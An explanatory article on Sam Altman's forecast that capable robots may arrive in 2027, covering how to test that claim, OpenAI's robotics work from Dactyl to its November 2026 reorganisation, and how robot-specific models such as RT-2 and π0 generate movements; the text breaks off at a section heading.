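# The prediction of capable real-world robots by 2027 and the state of robotics

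## What the forecast said and what would make it true

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and move to act on them. For most of its history, the field has produced robots that each do one job, such as welding the same seam on every car body, vacuuming floors, or carrying shelves across a warehouse. In recent years, companies and university groups have tried to build robots that can follow instructions in ordinary language in places nobody has prepared for them. These groups use much of the technology behind chatbots, and they disagree widely about when such robots will work well enough to matter.

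One of the best-known predicted dates for capable robots comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay on his blog, that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real ..." Altman didn't specify a robot, task, place or number, so anyone who asks whether the forecast is on course first has to decide what would count as fulfilling it.

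### The sentence and its neighbours

The forecast is the last of three statements Altman made, one for each year from 2025 to 2027. He wrote that 2025 "has seen" the arrival of agents, AI systems that carry out long pieces of work on a computer, and he mainly had programming in mind. He wrote that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can work out new insights, and only that 2027 "may" see capable robots. His confidence drops with each year. Strictly speaking, a "may" cannot turn out false, because even if no capable robot appears in 2027, one still might have. The forecast can be tested only if someone specifies what event would fulfill it.

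The middle prediction has come true. In September 2026 Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Altman had not expected this so soon. This is only weak evidence for the robot prediction, because programming and mathematics both happen inside a computer, where a failed attempt does almost no harm and another program can often check the answer. A robot, however, can break things when it fails, for example by dropping a glass.

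Earlier in 2025, Altman had given a bolder version on stage at AI Ascent, an event run by the venture capital firm Sequoia. In Sequoia's *OpenAI's Sam Altman on Building the 'Core AI Subscription' for Your Life*, he goes through the same three years, with coding agents in 2025 and scientific discoveries in 2026. For 2027, he guessed that progress would move into the physical world and that robots would "go from a curiosity to a serious economic creator of value". That is a much harder standard to meet than "can do tasks", and by June he had dropped the economic claim. Neither version seems to reflect a product schedule. At the same event, according to the transcript in Sequoia's *LIVE* (2025), Altman said that OpenAI had no master plan beyond making great models and good products, and that it took its research steps "one or two at a time".

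Later in the essay, Altman expands the economic claim, writing that robots that can build other robots "aren't that far off". He imagined people making the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", and those robots then operating the whole supply chain, including digging and refining minerals, driving trucks and running factories. They would produce more robots, which would build chip plants and data centres, and he wrote that the rate of progress would then be quite different. This scenario is conditional and has no date, so it is not a prediction of a self-building robot economy for 2027.

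### How early readers took it

Zvi Mowshowitz noticed the vagueness. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, his long and mostly critical commentary on the essay, called the three predictions bold, leaving aside the "may" and depending on what counts as "tasks in the real world" and "novel insights". Later in the commentary, though, he wrote as if Altman expected robots by 2028, and complained that nobody could expect that and superintelligence by 2035 and still think people would go on living much as before. Most readers probably disregarded the "may" too, which is one reason to judge the forecast by more than its literal wording.

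TechRadar took the sentence to be about humanoid robots, reasoning that people have designed the world for their own use. Altman mentions shape only in the passage about the first million robots, not in the forecast itself. In a response on Mowshowitz's page, one writer thought the real strangeness would begin on the day someone calls a plumber and five drones turn up with a plumbing snake and fix the problem in under half an hour. That scene would persuade nearly anyone that capable robots had arrived, even though it includes no humanoid.

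### The parts of a robot

A *robot arm* is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint. It usually has six or seven joints and stands on a floor, a table or a moving base. The *end effector* is the part at the end of the arm that touches things. It is often a gripper with two flat fingers, but it can also be a suction cup or a hand with several jointed fingers. A *humanoid* is a robot of roughly human form, with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Some people count only humanoids that walk, so figures from different sources may not be comparable.

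The *policy* is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. It is now usually a neural network, which engineers train on examples or by trial and error. Many times a second, the policy takes readings from the cameras and joint sensors and outputs a movement, which the motors carry out before new readings come in. People in the industry use "brain" to mean, roughly, the policy and any planning software above it. Altman considers the brain harder to make than the body, according to Parvez's (2026) Engadget article, *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*.

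*Teleoperation* is control of a robot by a person at a distance. Companies use it either to do a job through the robot or to perform a task repeatedly so that engineers can record the movements and train a policy on them. On film, both look identical to a robot working by itself, so a video is poor evidence about the policy unless it rules out teleoperation. An *intervention* is an occasion when a person has to correct, restart or take over from a robot that otherwise works alone. The number of interventions per hour is often more informative about a robot than a list of the things it can do.

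### Why the literal wording is already true

Taken literally, the forecast came true long before Altman made it. Robot arms have welded and painted cars for decades, and millions of homes have a robot vacuum cleaner. A self-driving taxi is also a robot by any engineer's definition. Fortune (2025), covering a conference on humanoids near Google's headquarters, reported that driverless cars from Google's affiliate Waymo were constantly carrying passengers on the streets nearby. At about the same time, Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, announced that its robot Digit would carry totes (plastic storage boxes) at a Texas distribution facility of the online retailer Mercado Libre.

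Altman cannot have meant any of these, or he would have had no reason to put their arrival two years away. His sentence is missing the word "general". Here, a general robot does many tasks on request, in places it has not seen before, without an engineer writing a new program each time.

Existing machines have one or two of the three properties. A factory arm could in principle perform thousands of tasks, but an engineer has to program each one, and the factory has to deliver every part to the same spot. A robot vacuum can handle living rooms its makers never saw, but it only vacuums. The driverless taxi comes closest, because it accepts a destination from a stranger and deals with whatever is on the road. But it only drives, which mostly requires avoiding contact with things.

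Having all three at once is much harder than having each separately, because the cases multiply. Fifty chores in a thousand kitchens make fifty thousand combinations, and moving the furniture adds more. No company can program or rehearse them all, so the policy has to handle combinations that were absent from its training. The forecast is essentially a prediction that robots will be able to generalise in this way.

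### Why easy things are hard for robots

Outsiders tend to misjudge progress in robotics because tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. A December 2025 headline on Fortune's *Brainstorm AI* page read "Backflips are easy, stairs are hard". Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who wrote in the 1980s that it was easier for computers to match an adult on an intelligence test than to match a one-year-old at perception and movement.

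Opening a door can be harder for a robot than doing a backflip. In a backflip, the robot moves only its own body on a flat floor, and its makers know the weight of every part and the strength of every motor. A policy can practise the jump in simulation as often as its makers like, and it needs to succeed in only one way. To open a door, the robot has to find the handle, discover whether it turns or pushes, grip it hard enough not to slip but softly enough not to jam, and follow the arc of a door whose weight and spring it learns about only by pulling. Engineers call this a *contact-rich task* because success depends on the forces between touching objects, which are hard to simulate and hard to see on camera. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* listed untangling cables and chopping vegetables among the simple jobs that AI-powered robots struggle with.

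People open doors using a lifetime of practice that they don't notice. Fortune (2026), in an article about the robot software company Skild, called this "sensory motor common sense" and described it as the barrier that the new software is meant to overcome. The article also attributes the difficulty to a lack of data. Language models were trained on text from the internet, but there is no comparable store of records of robots handling things. Skild's Deepak Pathak argued that the first company to deploy robots will win because its machines will gather the missing data as they work. He sells robot software, and his argument assumes that a robot can be useful enough to deploy before it has that data.

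Dancing and somersaults show that a robot has a good body and can control it well. Clearing a table in a home it has never been in is a much stronger demonstration, although it is less exciting to watch.

### Three standards

The forecast can reasonably be read in three very different ways. Each reading needs a test that somebody could apply on 31 December 2027 without arguing about what the words mean.

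Under the **demonstration standard**, the forecast is true if any developer's robot passes a fair public test by the end of 2027, whether or not anyone can buy the robot. A company can stage a video by choosing the task, the room and the best of many attempts, so outsiders need to control the test. They would name at least ten everyday tasks on the day, in a building new to the robot. The robot would have to complete most of them without teleoperation, and independent witnesses would publish its failures as well as its successes.

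**Useful paid work in places not built for robots.** A customer has to want the robot for what it does. The test is met if at least three customers with no stake in the maker have each paid for robots for six months, in homes, shops or workplaces that they did not rebuild for the purpose. The robots must also have done several different kinds of task there, and the customers must have chosen to continue. To complete six months by 31 December 2027, the work must start by the beginning of July.

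Whether such work makes economic sense depends on how often a person has to intervene. Suppose each intervention takes five minutes. If every robot needs one an hour, a single supervisor can keep at most twelve robots going, and fewer in practice, because calls for help overlap. If every robot needs one every ten minutes, the supervisor can manage only two, and the customer saves little. If a teleoperator does the job, the robot does not satisfy the forecast, because the labour has only moved elsewhere.

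**Automation at a scale that changes the economy.** Altman's essay gives a figure of a million humanoids. It makes sense to count robots of other shapes too if they do the varied paid work just described, which would exclude single-purpose carts. The evidence would have to come from delivery figures from makers and trade bodies, since official productivity statistics for 2027 will not appear until 2028.

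A million robots is, if anything, a lenient threshold. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so a robot that never stopped and worked as fast as a person could replace at most 4.2 workers. A million of them could therefore replace at most 4.2 million workers, roughly 2.5% of the American labour force of about 170 million. That would be a large change, but it would hardly create a new kind of economy. The number matters in Altman's scenario only because those robots go on to make more robots.

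Someone else might require fifty tasks instead of ten, or a year of work instead of six months. The exact figures matter less than choosing them in advance, because people who judge a vague forecast afterward usually find a test that gives the answer they wanted.

### What Altman has said since

Around the time of the essay, Altman often described the arrival of robots as something people would see in the street. In remarks quoted by Hola, he said the world had not really "had the humanoid robots moment yet" and that it would feel like science fiction when people out walking met "like seven robots that walk past you doing things or whatever." He also wrote in the essay that "Robots are not yet walking the streets". Streets full of working robots imply very large numbers of them, so this description fits the economic standard, or at least paid work that has become common.

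On 28 July 2026, Altman gave a new date on the podcast Invest Like The Best, saying that robotics would have its own "ChatGPT moment" in two to three years. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*, a set of notes on the episode, explains that ChatGPT had such an impact because anyone could try it instead of taking an expert's word. The moment for robots would come when an ordinary person types a command, watches a robot do something hard, perhaps without being in the room, and feels the same jolt that people felt with ChatGPT. A video of a robot dog doing a trick would not be enough. Long Yue's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, gives the same timeframe and condition.

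Two to three years from July 2026 runs from the middle of 2028 to the middle of 2029. The event he described fits an especially strict form of the demonstration standard, in which anyone can take part and the public sets the task. A company could pass the ten-task trial in front of chosen witnesses well before it was willing to open its robot to everyone, so the later date does not contradict the forecast. It is harder to reconcile with the version he gave at Sequoia's event, in which robots were to create serious economic value in 2027. For both to be right, robots would have to prove their value in business a year or more before ordinary people can try one and be impressed. That could happen, since industrial machines often work out of public view, but ChatGPT impressed the public before it proved its value in business.

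The exact wording should not be given too much weight, since the show's chapter list gives robotics only 75 seconds of a conversation of about an hour. But Altman made similar points elsewhere in the episode. Asked what still separated OpenAI's models from a genie that grants any wish, he answered that one could not yet tell a model to cure cancer, or to have a robot carry out a complex physical task, according to the Chinese transcript in Huxiu's *Sam Altman谈Kimi发布、蒸馏与AI安全* (2026). Long also reports him returning to the supply-chain idea, saying that OpenAI will eventually, and perhaps soon, have to make robots that automate the production of its power and chips. He added that it would be truly crazy if AI could do anything in the cloud while the physical world was still not automated.

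In September 2026 Altman discussed a robot of OpenAI's own in an hour-long interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief, published on 12 September as *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026). A day later a Russian technology site used his promise to show "something impressive" as the headline of *«Мы покажем что-то впечатляющее»* (Dexter, 2026). *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026) gives the fullest account in English. This report by the Bangladeshi news service bdnews24 relies on India Today and combines his comments to Fortune with those from an appearance on the Sources podcast. "I think we'll have a cool demo in 2027," Altman said, but he thought humanoids were unlikely to become common on the streets for several more years. He would not describe the robot's design, which he thought mattered less than "figuring out the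 brain".

A cool demo would meet only the weak form of the demonstration standard, since OpenAI would presumably choose what to show. Altman earlier described robots at scale as robots on the streets, which he now expects in the 2030s or shortly before. In these later remarks, he has not repeated his guess about economic value in 2027, so he no longer gives a date for paid work, the standard by which most buyers would judge a robot. However, he never tied the forecast to OpenAI's robot, so another company's robot could make it true next year, and a delay to OpenAI's demonstration would not make it false.

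## OpenAI's robotics work, from its first team to the 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI trained a robot hand, gave up robotics, invested in other companies' robots, began designing its own, and in November 2026 broke up the team designing them. Because Altman runs the company, its spending on robots is probably a better guide to his confidence in the forecast than the word "may".

### A hand that learned in simulation

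In 2016, before language models became its main interest, OpenAI included a robot that could do basic housework among its goals, according to Song Sihang (2026) in Huxiu's *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*. Its best-known result from those years was Dactyl, a system that controlled a five-fingered robot hand. Dactyl learned to turn a block to a requested position in 2018, and OpenAI showed it solving a Rubik's cube in October 2019.

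*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) explains that an existing program computed the moves and Dactyl's policy had to carry them out. Each move was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip of the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The hard part was doing this with one hand without dropping the cube.

The policy learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a score. It gained five points for each completed move and lost twenty for dropping the cube. On a real hand this would have taken far too long and worn out the hardware, so all the practice took place in simulation. The trouble with simulation is that it never quite matches the real machine, and a policy that works perfectly in one often fails on the other. OpenAI's way around this was *domain randomisation*, which works as follows:

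1. Engineers simulate the hand and the cube, and list the quantities they can't pin down exactly, such as friction, the size and mass of the cube, and the delay between a command and a movement.
2. For each practice run, the computer draws a random value for each quantity from a range. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the true value is 9.8) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.
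3. The policy practises in all of these slightly wrong worlds. A trick that depends on one exact value of friction fails in most of them, so the policy has to find movements that tolerate the differences.
4. If the ranges are wide enough, the real hand is just one more variation.

Engineers had chosen the ranges by hand for the block, but they automated the choice for the cube so that training would get harder only as fast as the policy improved. Each range starts as a single point, the value measured on the real robot. The program then picks one quantity, fixes it at one end of its current range, draws the others at random, and records how many moves the policy completes. After enough runs, it averages the results and moves that end of the range outward by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, or back in if it is below a lower one.

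OpenAI used the same method to train the software that located the cube through three cameras. A version trained without randomisation misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees on simulated images and by 129 degrees on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

The cube policy accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months, on 64 graphics processors and 920 other computers. Akkaya and colleagues then gave each version ten trials on the real hand, using a scramble that needed 43 moves (26 quarter turns and 17 flips). The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as difficult as solving it and easier to set up.

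| Training | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Average moves completed | Got through half the scramble | Got through all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
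| Same policy as the row above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate comes from two successes in ten trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The scramble was also close to the hardest possible, since nearly every position of the cube needs fewer than 26 quarter turns. Still, small errors compound over a long task. A policy that completes each move 96% of the time will get through 43 moves in a row on only about one attempt in six. Errors compound in the same way when a robot clears a table.

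The result was also fragile. When the team reran its 2018 block policy after a year of changes to the hand and the simulation, the average number of successful turns in a row fell from 18.8 to 4. The best policy trained with automatic ranges reached 32 on the same task, so the method helped. In videos, the cube policy kept going while researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe, but they did not measure how much these disturbances hurt its performance. The cube work was also limited to one hand and one object, in a cage full of cameras.

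### Why OpenAI stopped in 2020

OpenAI wound the team down in 2020, and cofounder Wojciech Zaremba publicly explained why on a podcast the next year. According to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), he said that there was little robot data and that other methods offered a more efficient path to artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities across the board. OpenAI also released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and the success of ChatGPT in 2022 made the decision look very good.

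Dactyl learned in simulation, without recordings of people turning cubes, but the team had built that simulation for one object and one hand. A robot that also loads dishwashers and folds shirts would need many more simulations, including some of cloth and water, which are harder to simulate than a cube. The alternative is to record real robots, but Song points out that equipment breaks, collection is slow, and experience with one hand may not carry over to another. The text used to train language models, by contrast, was already on the internet.

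OpenAI left robotics in 2020 mainly because learning about the physical world took more resources than learning from text. Anyone who thinks robots will be capable in 2027 has to believe that this gap has narrowed, or that what a model learns from text and images now makes up for it.

### Investing in other companies' robots

OpenAI next tried to supply AI models for robots that other companies built. In 2023 its startup fund led a $23.5 million investment in 1X, a Norwegian maker of humanoids, as 42号电波's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) recounts. In February 2024 OpenAI joined a $675 million round for the Californian company Figure and agreed to develop AI models for its humanoids. A month later Figure showed a robot that identified the things on a table, handed over an apple and cleared away dishes while answering questions.

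The partnership lasted about a year. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, ended it and brought the work in-house, arguing that robots can't work at scale if different companies supply the AI and the body. Figure soon released its own model, Helix. Adcock had a commercial interest in this argument, since a robot maker that relies on another company's AI can lose that supplier or end up competing with it. But the argument also has technical merit, because the AI company needs to learn from failures such as dropped cups and jammed grippers, and the robot maker is the one that sees them. Separate firms have to agree on who collects that data and who owns it.

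OpenAI seems to have come round to Adcock's view, because it was already preparing to make hardware before he left.

### A laboratory and a plan for hardware

In November 2024 Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on hardware at Apple and on Meta's Orion glasses, joined OpenAI to lead robotics and consumer hardware. Two months later the company advertised its first robot hardware jobs. VentureBeat's *OpenAI has begun building out its robotics team* called this OpenAI's heaviest investment yet in its own robotics division.

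In February 2025, the month the Figure partnership ended, OpenAI began setting up a laboratory in San Francisco to collect the data it had lacked in 2020. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) summarises Business Insider's January 2026 investigation of the laboratory. By then it had grown more than fourfold, and about 100 people worked there in three shifts. They used 3D-printed controllers to teleoperate Franka robot arms, a model common in research, while cameras recorded the scene. They started with simple tasks, such as putting a rubber duck in a cup, and later folded clothes and put bread in a toaster. The laboratory also had one roughly humanoid machine, but the operators mostly used the arms.

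When Altman published his forecast in June 2025, OpenAI's new robot laboratory was about four months old. He may well have known of promising results that OpenAI had not published, but the company had no robot of its own near completion that would explain the choice of 2027.

OpenAI's spending on robotics rose in 2026. In January it invited American manufacturers to submit proposals to supply parts including motors, gearboxes and power electronics, and planned to choose suppliers in 2027. It also planned a second laboratory in Richmond, across the bay from San Francisco. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that in March OpenAI signed for a 200,000-square-foot robotics site in the Bay Area, which is probably the same place. Kalinowski, whom OpenAI had hired to lead the expansion, resigned that month over the company's work with the Pentagon, but the expansion went ahead.

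On 31 May Altman publicly invited applications to "OpenAI Robotics". He said the group had grown over the previous year out of research on simulating the world, led by Aditya Ramesh, who had been central to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E and video generator Sora. In the short term, the group would make robots to help skilled workers build infrastructure, and Altman imagined a personal robot for everyone in the long term.

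### What the job advertisements show

The number of robotics openings on OpenAI's site rose from 11 in May to 27 in September, some with base salaries of up to $500,000. In August, robotics accounted for 23 of the company's 734 openings, or about 3%. These counts don't show how many people OpenAI hired, since companies sometimes advertise jobs they never fill. The job descriptions are more informative, because most are for roles that a company would not need if it only wanted to write software for other people's robots.

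Three of the August openings were for engineers to design *actuators*, the units that move a robot's joints. One would work on the whole unit, one on the magnetic design of the motor and one on the gears. OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Actuators* covers motors, gears, sensing, electronics and firmware, from early prototypes to production. Companies can buy all of this ready-made, but 42号电波 gives a good reason for OpenAI to design its own, which is that the joints affect what a policy can learn. If the gears have play in them, the hand lands a millimetre or two from where the policy sent it. If the motors weaken as they heat up, movements that worked in the first hour may fail in the third. A joint that gives way when pushed also makes contact with objects much safer. A company that designs both the joint and the policy can fix a problem in whichever is easier to change.

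In August 2026, OpenAI also advertised for an engineer to design sensors for touch, force and the position of the robot's own parts, which matter most in tasks that involve a lot of physical contact. Another opening was for "soft goods" design, which usually means fabric and padding. These would suit a robot that works close to people, though the job title alone doesn't prove that OpenAI was planning one.

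Other jobs concerned data. OpenAI's *Field Engineer* would keep a fleet of robot workstations running to produce recordings.

The most ambitious advertisement, OpenAI's *Technical Commodity Manager*, was for someone to buy parts. It begins "We're a growing hardware company" and describes a supply chain that would serve research first, then the introduction of a new product, and then high-volume manufacturing. The salary was $157,000 to $196,000. The job included building relationships with many suppliers from scratch, which suggests that the plan is at a very early stage. OpenAI is still looking for someone to find its gear suppliers in the second half of 2026, so it is unlikely to deliver robots in large numbers in 2027, although it could certainly build a few for a demonstration.

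### The humanoid

In October 2026 Altman confirmed that OpenAI would build a humanoid, as Gulf Times' *OpenAI confirms plans to build humanoid robot* (2026) reported. The usual argument for the human form is that doors, stairs and tools already suit it. Another is that a policy may be able to learn more from the huge amount of video of people doing things if the robot's hands and arms resemble ours.

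Neither argument settles the matter. Legs use energy, legged robots can fall over, and most of the tasks OpenAI recorded in San Francisco needed only arms bolted to a table. In its job advertisements, OpenAI referred to "a broad range of robotic form factors". A robot that helps skilled workers build infrastructure does not have to look human either. Business Insider reported that the early uses OpenAI had in mind included data centres, where floors are flat and a wheeled base would be enough. The human shape makes more sense for the long-term goal of a personal robot that can do anything in anyone's home.

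Using the robots in its own data centres would give OpenAI one advantage, since it could be its own first customer and keep all the data from their work. But this work would not meet the paid-work standard, which requires customers with no stake in the maker.

### The November 2026 reorganisation

On 13 November, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its stand-alone robotics team. Shao, reporting for Fortune, had found the company's reserved booth empty at CoRL, a leading academic conference on robot learning, in Austin. The researchers joined the main research organisation under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and the applied robotics and hardware teams joined the Applied organisation under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The robotics work was closer to two years old, although many headlines treated the team as less than six months old. Altman had publicly called for applicants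 166 days earlier.

The company told Shao that the change would speed up robotics. At the start of 2026, its researchers had assumed that the best route was to build on video models such as Sora. A video model has to capture something about how glasses fall to make a convincing film of one falling off a table, and the researchers planned to transfer that knowledge into a policy for robots. Then general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, proved able to control robots directly, and OpenAI concluded that the researchers would be more useful working on those models. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took this to mean that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem".

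The other explanation is money. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter, while it was seeking new funding and preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027. It had already shut down some projects, including Sora, to free computing power for more profitable work, and its leaders had told staff to drop "side quests". Shao says Altman gave that order in 2025, while Song says it came from Fidji Simo, then head of applications, in March 2026. Both dates are well before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

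According to a Wall Street Journal report from May, summarised by 凤凰网科技, Altman had considered turning robotics and consumer hardware into separate businesses that could raise their own funds from investors. He dropped the idea, partly because OpenAI might still have had to include their losses in its own accounts. His interest in outside funding is further evidence that money was a worry, since it suggests he thought the projects were expensive or would become so.

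The reorganisation looks like a poor way to save money. OpenAI moved people between departments and announced no dismissals. After the news came out, OpenAI engineer David Schnurr wrote that robotics research was continuing and that 15 related jobs were open, according to 智东西's *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (2026). That is fewer than the 27 open in September, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of job. Closing the San Francisco laboratory would also have saved little. If each of its 100 data collectors costs $100,000 a year, which is only a guess, the total is $10 million, or about a thousandth of one quarter's loss. Computing power is a more plausible constraint, since training a separate family of video and robot models would compete with the main models for chips.

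The company's explanation accounts better for what happened to the researchers. Their group had grown out of work on video models, so once OpenAI lost faith in that approach, it had little reason to keep them apart from the people who train GPT. Evidence also came from within the team. After GPT-6 Astra came out, Thijs Simonian, a member of the robotics staff, posted a video of the model using a cheap robot arm to draw the Golden Gate Bridge four times, improving with each attempt.

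But this explanation applies much less to the hardware teams, because a robot needs motors however capable its language model is. Cost pressure also helps to explain why the change came so fast, weeks after OpenAI had been advertising for gear designers. The two explanations overlap, since OpenAI's decision to cut back Sora to save computing power must have made a robotics plan based on Sora less attractive. Most likely, GPT-6 Astra gave OpenAI a good technical reason to merge the research at a time when any separate, expensive project was already hard to defend.

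By 14 November OpenAI had not said how much money, staff or computing power robotics would get, or whether the laboratory and the prototype robot would continue as before. Those decisions will be more informative than the organisation chart. If OpenAI keeps paying for motors and data collection, the technical explanation will look right, but if the hardware jobs disappear and OpenAI chooses no suppliers in 2027, cost was probably the main reason.

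OpenAI's humanoid now depends on two departments. Chen oversees the people who work on its brain, and Brockman oversees those who work on its body. This is a milder form of the arrangement that Adcock gave up on in 2025. It may work better within one company, where nobody has to negotiate over who owns the data, but OpenAI has little more than a year to make it work if it is to show the robot in 2027.

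## The case for AI models trained specially for robots

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that makes models only for robots, trains them on records of robots moving and expects such models to be the ones that make robots useful. So do Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, Figure, Skild AI, Generalist, Nvidia and a number of Chinese laboratories. OpenAI, by contrast, was betting that a general-purpose model can learn to run robots when it moved its robotics researchers in with the people who train GPT.

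Supporters of robot-specific models argue that text leaves out physical details that robots need. A recipe may include folding in egg whites, for example, without specifying how hard to press the spatula. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) argue in *π0* that a language model's understanding of physical interaction is "based entirely on abstract descriptions", so a versatile robot needs data from robots. Supporters also argue that robots need models that respond quickly. A glass that slides off a table hits the floor in under half a second, so even a very capable policy will be too late if it takes several seconds to choose an action.

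These groups can all start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it further on robot data until it outputs movements. The result is called a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Roughly speaking, it learns what a mug is from web data and how to pick one up from robot data.

### Movements written as text

Language models read and write *tokens*, short pieces of text that the model handles as numbers. In 2023 Google DeepMind got such a model to produce robot movements by writing the movements as tokens too. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) represents each command to a robot arm as eight whole numbers. Three give the gripper's shift in each direction, three give its rotation, one gives its opening, and one indicates whether the task is finished. Apart from the last, each number has 256 possible values. If the gripper can shift by up to 10 centimetres either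 way in one command, neighbouring values are about 0.8 millimetres apart.

Training then looks like ordinary question answering. The model receives a camera image and is asked what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, and the correct answer is a line of numbers from a recorded demonstration. Thirteen robots made the recordings over 17 months in an office kitchen. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) puts the total at about 130,000 demonstrations. Brohan and colleagues kept the model's original web data in the training mix because a model trained on robot data alone generalised less well.

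Across about 6,000 trials, the web data helped RT-2 choose objects for tasks that nobody had recorded a robot doing. When asked for something to use as a hammer, it could choose a rock, and for a tired person it could choose an energy drink. But all of its movements, such as reaching, gripping and placing, came from the robot data, and the web data added no new physical skills.

RT-2 was also slow. Its largest version had 55 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It ran in a data centre and sent the robot one to three commands a second. A version with 5 billion parameters sent about five a second. A robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, needs 14 numbers per command, so a model of this type would have to write 700 tokens a second to send 50 commands a second.

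### Action chunks and flow matching

Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, outputs a sequence of 50 commands at once, called an *action chunk*, instead of generating numbers one at a time. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, a chunk covers one second of movement. A model with 3 billion parameters processes the camera images and the instruction, and a network with 300 million parameters, the *action expert*, turns the result into a chunk.

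The obvious way to train the action expert, having it predict the recorded chunk directly, goes wrong when people do the same thing in different ways. Suppose a robot has to reach past a mug, and the operators in the recordings went ten centimetres to the left half the time and ten centimetres to the right half the time. A network trained to minimise its average squared error will predict the middle, and the arm will hit the mug.

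*Flow matching* solves this problem by starting from random numbers and gradually turning them into one of the recorded ways of moving. Training works like this:

1. Take a recorded chunk A and draw a chunk of random noise e of the same length.
2. Pick a number t between 0 and 1 and mix the two: x = tA + (1 − t)e. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recording.
3. Give the network x, t, the camera images and the instruction, and train it to predict A − e, the direction from the noise to the recording.

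To generate a movement, the robot's computer draws fresh noise, asks the network for the direction, moves the numbers a short way along it, and asks again, until t reaches 1. π0 does this in ten steps. (Black and colleagues print the target as e − A, but their rule for generating a chunk needs A − e.)

In the mug example, suppose a chunk is a single number, −1 for left and +1 for right, and a training example has A = 1, e = −0.4 and t = 0.5. The mixture is x = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.3, and the correct direction is 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4. The network receives only the 0.3, which could also have come from A = −1 and e = 1.6, with a direction of −2.6. Noise of 1.6 is rarer than noise of −0.4, so the first explanation is about 3.3 times as likely as the second. The best single prediction is the average of the two directions weighted by likelihood, about 0.47.

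In general, the best prediction is (m − x)/(1 − t), where m is the average of the recorded actions that could have produced x. For these two actions and standard normal noise, m = tanh(xt/(1 − t)²). A perfectly trained network that starts from a noise value of 0.6 and takes four steps would do the following:

| t | Current value x | Predicted direction | Value after moving a quarter of the way along it |
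|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | −0.600 | 0.450 |
| 0.25 | 0.450 | −0.337 | 0.366 |
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.516 | 0.495 |
| 0.75 | 0.495 | 2.020 | 1.000 |

The value first drifts toward the middle, because pure noise contains no information about which side to choose. It then moves to the right and ends at exactly the movement the operators made. The same procedure ends at −1 when it starts from −0.6, so the arm goes left on some attempts and right on others, but never hits the mug. A real chunk for a two-armed robot has 700 numbers instead of one, and the network adjusts all of them together.

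### Slow planning and fast movement

An instruction such as "clean the bedroom" is too vague to turn into one second of movement. Most developers therefore split the work between a slow part that decides what to do next and a fast part that does it. *RoboColosseum* (2026) explains that in Nvidia's GR00T, a module that processes images and language feeds a separate module that generates movements. Physical Intelligence's April 2025 model, π0.5, uses one network for both jobs. The network writes a short next step, such as "pick up the pillow", then produces action chunks for that step. It updates the step much less often than it produces chunks.

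*π0.5* (2025) compared several ways to plan a robot's steps. The full model did best, even beating a version in which a human expert chose each step. OpenAI's GPT-4, choosing from a list of common steps, did worst, but it dates from 2023, so its result tells us little about GPT-6 Astra. The second-best version was trained to write steps but wrote none while the robot was working. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning how chores break down into steps, and less from planning on the spot.

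Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, adds pictures to the plan, because an instruction like "open the fridge door" doesn't specify where to grip the handle. A separate image generator draws what the robot's cameras should see when the step is complete, and the policy works toward that picture. Ai, Amin and colleagues report in *π0.7* that the generator draws a new picture when the step changes or after four seconds. On most of the company's robots, the motors get a command every 0.02 seconds. The policy produces commands in chunks of 50 and replaces each chunk after 15 or 25 commands, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The robot keeps carrying out the old chunk while the network works out the next one, and the developers trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 0.24 seconds.

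### Homes the robot had never seen

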